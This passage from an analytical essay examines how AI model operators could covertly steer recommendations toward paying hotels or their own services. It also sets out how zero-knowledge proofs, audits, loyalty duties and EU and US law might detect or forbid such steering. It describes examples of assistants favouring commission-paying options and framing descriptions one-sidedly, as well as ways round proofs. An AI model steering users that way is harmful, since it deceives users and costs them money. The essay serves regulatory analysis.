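The buyer can't tell from the 12 whether the first digit is 1 or 0, because 2¹⁰ also leaves a remainder of 12. Suppose the buyer offers $3. The seller reveals the first exponent, 4, and the buyer checks that 3⁴ leaves a remainder of 12. The first digit must therefore be 1, so the price is at least $4 and there is no sale. The buyer learns nothing more about the price. For other offers, revealing whole digits could give away too much, so the seller would use a zero-knowledge proof instead.

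With numbers this small, the seller could cheat by finding the exponent 10 and claiming that the first digit was 0. Canetti and colleagues use primes so large that finding a second exponent would be infeasible. Like the encryption in web browsers, the method assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, and it leaves a tiny chance of error. For simple prices, the calculations are light enough to run on a smartwatch. Users would rely on software, checked by independent experts, to do the mathematics.

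The method works for any rule and any property that the operator can state exactly. It can even hide whether the rule is deferred acceptance. In the three-user market, a proof that the rule is stable would not rule out the matching that gives every user their last choice, because that matching is stable. But if the operator also proved that the rule was strategy-proof for users, users would know that it was user-proposing deferred acceptance. A further proof that the operator had followed the rule would then rule out both the $60 matching and the $90 one.

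An operator could also try to prove that its recommendations are payoff-invariant, since that property has an exact definition. Proving this about a large language model would be far harder than proving it about a simple price. The operator should publish a single commitment for all users, because otherwise it could commit to a different rule with each one.

Another difficulty is that the main version of the method does not hide users' reports from other users, and few travellers would want to publish their preferences. Canetti and colleagues say that an earlier version of their paper included an extension that also hides the reports.

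### What a proof leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof establishes only the statement the operator chose to prove. In the earlier hotel example, the Harbour was worth $50 to the traveller and the Station $44, and the Station paid the higher commission. Suppose the operator records the Station's value as $52 because of that commission. A rule that picks the hotel with the higher recorded value will recommend the Station. The traveller gets the worse hotel even though the rule ignores commissions, the operator follows it exactly, and every proof is valid.

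The same problem affects any input the operator supplies, including the preferences the assistant recorded and the number of rooms left. Hotels could confirm how many rooms they had, and the traveller could check her own preferences if she saw them. But nobody has a comparable record of how well a hotel would have suited her. Biased training data could also skew the quality scores before the committed rule used them.

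Inventing participants is another way to get around a proof. Lovén and colleagues tested software that checks published bids and found that it accepted a fake bidder once they removed the check against a list of genuine participants. Such a list is hard to keep in a market where one developer can register an AI agent under many names.

Zero-knowledge proofs are harder still to apply to an assistant's wording. Canetti and colleagues note that in many possible uses of these proofs, it is unclear exactly what to prove. They say there is wide agreement on the exact statements that matter in their own setting, namely that taking part leaves nobody worse off and that honest reporting is each participant's best policy. There is no such agreement on what makes a description neutral. An operator could prove that its rule ranked the Harbour first, while its assistant mentioned the Harbour's thin walls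 but not the Station's.

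## What a rule against hidden steering could require

Laws and proposals contain five main candidates for a rule against hidden steering. The rule could require an assistant's operator to tell users about payments, ignore the payments, be loyal to the user, stay separate from the services its assistant recommends, or let users switch to another assistant.

Three cases help to compare them. In the first, two hotels suit a traveller equally well and the operator picks the one that pays the higher commission. In the second, the operator recommends its own restaurant-booking service, which is better than the rival service. In the third, the operator saves money by answering a question with a cheaper model that is good enough.

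### Telling users about payments

A disclosure rule could require the operator to tell the user, before she acts, which options earn the operator more and whether this can affect the recommendations. All three cases would be lawful under such a rule if she knew this.

Disclosure takes little effort and doesn't require a regulator to decide which hotel is best. A user who knows about a commission can give the advice less weight or look elsewhere. In the insurance example, customers who understood the adviser's incentives did better than those who didn't.

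But a user who knows that advice is biased still doesn't know what honest advice would have been, which is why Dana gained nothing from advice she knew was steered. In the book experiment, labels also had little measurable effect on what people chose.

### Ignoring the payments

The second requirement is payoff-invariance, which means recommendations would have to stay the same whatever each provider pays or costs the operator. An auditor can test this by comparing paired runs that differ only in those amounts, without knowing which hotel is better.

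Providers would have little reason to pay under this rule. If the Harbour gets the same recommendations whether it pays $20 or nothing, it will prefer to pay nothing, and so will every other hotel. The operator couldn't respond by dropping the hotels that don't pay, because its recommendations would then depend on payments again. A more practical version of the rule would let the operator charge all providers the same published fee and require payoff-invariance only among those that accept. Users would need to know that the recommendations leave out providers that declined the fee.

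Payoff-invariance doesn't make advice good, either. An assistant that always recommends the first hotel in the alphabet passes the test.

### Loyalty, and whether a conflict is a wrong in itself

A duty of loyalty, as Lange states it, requires the company to act in the user's interests and not to put its own interests or anyone else's ahead of them. He thinks a company takes on this duty when it designs an assistant to appear to act for the user and so invites her to rely on it. The duty would apply to a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and told a lot about herself, but the case for applying it to a tool used for a single session is much weaker.

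Such a broad duty has the advantage of covering tricks nobody thought to ban. If an operator's quality scores slowly drift in favour of the hotels that pay it well, a list of forbidden payments might not cover this, but it is clearly disloyal.

Lange also argues that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if it harms nobody. The user can't check whose interests the company serves, so she has to rely on its judgement. Relying on a conflicted judgement is unsafe, even if the company means well or the particular decision is good. The user is therefore entitled to protection from conflicted judgement itself, as well as from its bad results. Lange compares the company to a trustee who breaches her duty by investing trust money in a venture from which she personally profits, even if the venture succeeds.

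On this view, the company must do more than correct the assistant's answers, because it would still have the same interest and the same control when it makes its next decision. It must eliminate the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that its judgement isn't affected, and if that is also impossible, it must stop the activity. Lange suggests neutralising a conflict through measures such as separate teams for commercial targets and for design, independent review of training, and records of why the company made each decision.

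He is mainly concerned with companies that try to maximise engagement. He thinks their conflict of interest is harder to neutralise than a financial adviser's commission, because they often train their models to increase the engagement that earns them money. Hotel commissions are more like the adviser's, since an operator can keep the list of commissions from the model.

One reply is that the trustee rule forbids all investments that bring the trustee a personal profit because courts can rarely find out whether the trustee would have made them anyway. With an assistant, an auditor can change the commission and run the request again. If the answers stay the same, it is hard to say what the user has lost. The conflict of interest would then be a good reason to inspect the operator, but not a wrong in itself.

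The user might also have agreed to the conflict. A traveller, for example, might happily let commissions decide between equally good options in return for a free assistant. Lange mentions that the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel see fiduciary duties as the terms the two sides would have chosen if they had bargained, but doesn't try to settle whether they are right.

The first reply holds only for steering that the test can detect. The test can miss biased training data, and it doesn't cover updates made afterward. Lange's case for safeguards inside the company is much stronger for these hidden influences than for a commission that an auditor can vary.

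Lange also answers objections that Lina Khan and David Pozen raised to broader proposals for fiduciary duties on digital platforms. They argued that the conflict is built into the business, that the duty would be hard to enforce at scale, and that calling companies fiduciaries might hinder stronger measures. Lange limits his account to extended relationships and presents it as a complement to regulation and competition policy. This makes the duty easier to defend, but it may leave out the one-off purchases from which users learn least.

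### Separating the assistant from the services

A strict separation rule would forbid an operator from owning or taking money from any provider that its assistant can recommend. This would remove the motive for most steering, so nobody would have to detect bias in individual answers. Airline reservation systems eventually became more independent this way when the US airlines sold most of their stakes in them.

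Separation can also leave users worse off. Suppose the operator's restaurant-booking service is worth $10 a month to a user and a rival service is worth $7. The operator could sell its service and keep recommending it, so the user wouldn't necessarily lose the $3 difference. But if the operator had improved the service only because it expected its assistant to send customers there, a ban on ownership might have prevented the improvement.

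The rule is even harder to apply to models. An operator that builds its own models would have to buy every answer from another company, and would still save money by choosing the cheapest supplier.

A weaker rule would allow ownership and commissions but keep payment data from the staff and software that choose providers. This would be easier to comply with, but managers who see both the payment data and the choices could still reward those staff for changes that happen to raise revenue.

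### The right to choose another assistant

The fifth requirement would let a user connect any assistant to her devices and to the providers she deals with, and take her history and recorded preferences with her when she switches assistants. It wouldn't require regulators to define good advice. A second assistant with different interests could also reveal what the first one left out.

However, users have to notice bad advice before they can leave because of it, and most participants in the book experiment noticed nothing.

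Providers can also try to block independent assistants. Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, but a US appeals court vacated it in August 2026, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). On the record before it, the court held that under the federal computer-fraud law, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The ruling helps independent assistants but doesn't establish a general right to use them.

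### How the requirements treat the three cases

The table has two rows for loyalty because it matters whether we judge loyalty by results or, as Lange does, by what the operator bases its decisions on.

| Requirement | Commission breaks a tie | Own service is better | Cheaper model is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Allowed if the user knows | Allowed if the user knows | Allowed if the user knows |
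| Payoff-invariance | Forbidden | Allowed if the operator would recommend it anyway | Forbidden if the saving decided the choice |
| Loyalty, judged by results | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Loyalty, judged by the basis of the decision | Probably a breach | A breach unless the operator neutralises the conflict | Probably a breach if the saving decided the choice |
| Strict separation | Cannot arise, since there are no commissions | Forbidden while the operator owns the service | Forbidden if the rule covers the operator's own models |
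| Right to switch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The fourth row is marked "probably" because Lange's account supports two answers. He writes that loyalty doesn't stop a company from considering commercial factors, only from acting on them in ways that trade the user's interests against its own. A true tie involves no such trade. But he also counts the trustee's successful investment as a breach, even though it doesn't hurt anyone.

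A choice can satisfy either payoff-invariance or loyalty while violating the other. If the cheaper model does the job just as well, an operator that chooses it to save money violates payoff-invariance but not a duty of loyalty judged by results. An assistant that favours a mediocre hotel because it belongs to the chief executive's brother is plainly disloyal, but its rule is payoff-invariant if the hotel pays the operator nothing and the assistant would recommend it whatever anyone paid.

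Lange's position differs more subtly from payoff-invariance when the assistant recommends the operator's own service. Payoff-invariance is satisfied if the operator would recommend the service without owning it. Lange would still want safeguards, because the operator could later change its recommendation rule.

A compromise would let the operator consider its own gain only among options that are nearly as good for the user as the best one. If *v*ᵢ is the value of option *i* to her, the operator could choose any option with

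*v*ᵢ ≥ max *v* − ε,

where ε is a published tolerance. With ε set at 50 cents, she could lose at most 50 cents on each choice. This would allow true ties and some cheaper models, and it would prevent the operator from quietly treating an $8 difference as a tie. But someone has to measure the values.

### Best execution in securities trading

Stockbrokers already have a duty that regulators can measure in this way. When a client asks a broker to buy a share, the broker usually chooses where to buy it, and some trading firms pay brokers to send them orders. Article 27 of MiFID II, the EU's main investment-services directive, requires brokers to take "all sufficient steps" to get the best possible result. For ordinary clients, the main test is the total price including costs. Brokers must have a policy for executing orders, monitor how well it works, and be able to show clients that they followed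 it.

Suppose a client orders 100 shares when the best available price is $20.00. Her broker sends the order to a dealer that charges $20.02 and pays the broker half a cent per share. She overpays by $2 and the broker earns 50 cents. Anyone with time-stamped records of the order and market prices can work this out.

Such records can support enforcement, as the case of the American brokerage Robinhood shows. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Robinhood had misled customers about the payments it received from trading firms, and that worse prices had cost customers $34.1 million more than they saved by paying no commission. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The EU has since banned brokers from taking such payments for retail clients' orders, and the last national exemptions expired in June 2026. European brokers therefore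 face both a measurable duty and a form of separation.

Liu considers best execution the closest regulatory precedent for a measured duty, but doesn't think its methods transfer to travel recommendations. That seems right for the choice of hotel, because a share is the same wherever the broker buys it, while two hotels are different products. Recommending a hotel is more like recommending which share to buy, which financial regulators cover with a vaguer duty to give suitable advice.

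The methods do work when the user has already chosen a product. If several sites sell the same room on the same terms, an auditor can compare the price the traveller paid with the lowest price available at the time. The choice between AI models is an intermediate case. An operator could send a random sample of questions to both its cheap and expensive models and have independent graders compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This would give a reasonable estimate of what users lose on average, though graders may miss the same errors that users do.

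### What European law already requires

Since July 2020, the EU's platform-to-business regulation has required search engines, and platforms that connect businesses with consumers, to describe the main factors that determine ranking. If businesses can pay to influence their ranking, operators must explain how. Operators must also describe any special treatment they give their own services, but they don't have to publish their algorithms.

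The regulation probably covers an assistant that searches the web, or one that books hotels under contracts with those hotels. But it requires only a general description and doesn't forbid favouring anyone. It may also be repealed as part of a wider package of changes, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. That package was still at the draft report stage in Parliament in late June 2026, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), so the regulation probably still applied in December.

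A rule on paid search placement is closer to a ban on hidden steering. Since May 2022, the EU's list of practices that are always unfair has included showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. The directive that added this practice explains in its recitals that a higher commission counts as an indirect payment if it leads to a higher ranking. An operator that secretly ranks hotels by commission is therefore already breaking EU law if its answer counts as a search result. A list of hotels in a chat very likely counts, but it is less clear whether a single spoken suggestion does. The rule doesn't cover rankings that favor an operator's own services or lower its running costs, because nobody pays for those rankings.

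On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT's search function is now subject to duties on risk assessment, independent audits and access to data, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*.

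These duties could give auditors the access they need, but the duties don't require anyone to test whether commissions change the answers. The act's ban on manipulative design applies only to online platforms, a category that doesn't include search engines. According to a policy brief by the DSA Observatory (2026), neither the rules on systemic risk nor those on manipulative design give consumers concrete rights they can use against a platform.

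The Digital Markets Act forbids a "gatekeeper", a very large company that the Commission has designated for a particular service, from favouring its own products over similar ones from others when it ranks them. The Act's definition of ranking covers virtual assistants, even when they give only one result. The ban would still let a service come first on its merits, so it handles the second case much as payoff-invariance does. Gatekeepers must also let users change certain defaults, which is a limited version of the right to switch.

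But the act covers only designated services. The first designations, in September 2023, included Google Search but no virtual assistant. The ban probably applies to AI Mode, which is part of Google Search, but not to assistants from companies that aren't gatekeepers. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the act takes its definition of a search engine from the platform-to-business regulation. Repealing that regulation would mean renegotiating the act, which Göhsl thinks is necessary anyway to adapt it to AI.

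### The American endorsement guides

The US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides require people who promote a product to disclose any connection with the seller, typically a commission, that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight it gives the endorsement. The guides explain how the agency applies the general ban on deceptive practices and aren't binding rules themselves.

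The US Federal Trade Commission wrote its Endorsement Guides for advertisements and reviewers, and it isn't settled when an assistant's answer counts as an endorsement. The general ban on deceptive practices may matter more. In 2020 the agency took action against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, alleging that it called its rankings objective while selling higher positions to the companies it ranked. An assistant's operator could face the same charge if it falsely promised unbiased recommendations, but the case would be harder if it had promised nothing.

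### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and it would apply 12 months after it enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain widespread violations. It would replace the current law on unfair commercial practices but keep that law's list of banned practices, according to the explanatory memorandum of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

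The proposal includes the first EU rules written specifically for AI agents that buy things. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the law professor Christoph Busch says that neither the Digital Services Act nor the EU's AI Act regulates such agents. He called for rules on them in August 2025.

Under Article 26, a user would have to decide at first use whether to confirm every contract, only some kinds, or none. Whatever she chose, the agent would have to get her confirmation if its operator was paid for proposing the contract or had a conflict of interest with the seller. This looks like a strong disclosure rule, though the law firm William Fry, writing for Legal 500, describes it as a duty of loyalty in the form of a product specification. The clause would not stop the operator from proposing the worse of two hotels, as long as the user confirmed the contract.

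If an agent makes thirty purchases a month from shops that pay it, it would have to interrupt its user thirty times, and she may soon start confirming without reading the notices. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) similarly argues that the whole proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. But the interruptions would also make commission-funded agents less convenient than subscription-funded ones. This could push operators to give up commissions, which would probably protect users better than the notices would.

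Article 26 would cover the first two cases if the agent could complete the booking, but not the third, because choosing a cheaper model involves no contract with a seller. It also leaves out financial services and assistants that only give advice. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that a simple program that reorders groceries by fixed rules could be covered, even if the user approves every purchase.

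Article 10 may be the more important provision for assistants that only advise. It would forbid any business from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, which would close the gap that the Digital Services Act leaves for search engines. Regulators would still have to show that an assistant's answers were manipulative. The legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

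### What enforcement would need

Liu observes that existing laws, from the Digital Services Act to the endorsement guides, identify the harm but include no method for measuring whether a company's own assistant is causing it. Each of the five requirements would need different evidence.

| Requirement | Logs and records | Access for auditors | What the operator publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Each payment, and the notice the user saw | Contracts with providers | Which kinds of payment can affect ranking |
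| Payoff-invariance | The options considered, their order and scores, and the operator's gain from each | A test copy in which the auditor can change the payments | The ranking criteria and any tolerance |
| Loyalty | Reasons for design decisions, staff targets and results of internal experiments | Training and evaluation procedures | How the company handles conflicts |
| Separation | Who or what has read the payment data | Ownership records and accounts | Which providers it owns or takes money from |
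| Right to switch | Refused connections and failed transfers | The systems that connect assistants and providers | Technical standards for connecting and moving data |

Published criteria are the easiest of these to implement, and they help providers, who know facts about themselves that an auditor doesn't, so a hotel that meets every criterion but is never recommended can complain. But a criterion as vague as "relevance" can hide almost any steering, and very detailed criteria make it easier for providers to game the ranking. Cryptographic proofs could help an operator show that it followed a detailed rule without publishing the rule.

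Logs are more informative but contain users' conversations, so auditors should see them only under strict limits. The operator also has to record its reasons and scores when it makes the recommendation, because an explanation that the model gives months later may be unrelated to the real cause. The operator would have to keep old versions of the model too, because testing the current version can't show how an earlier one treated commissions.
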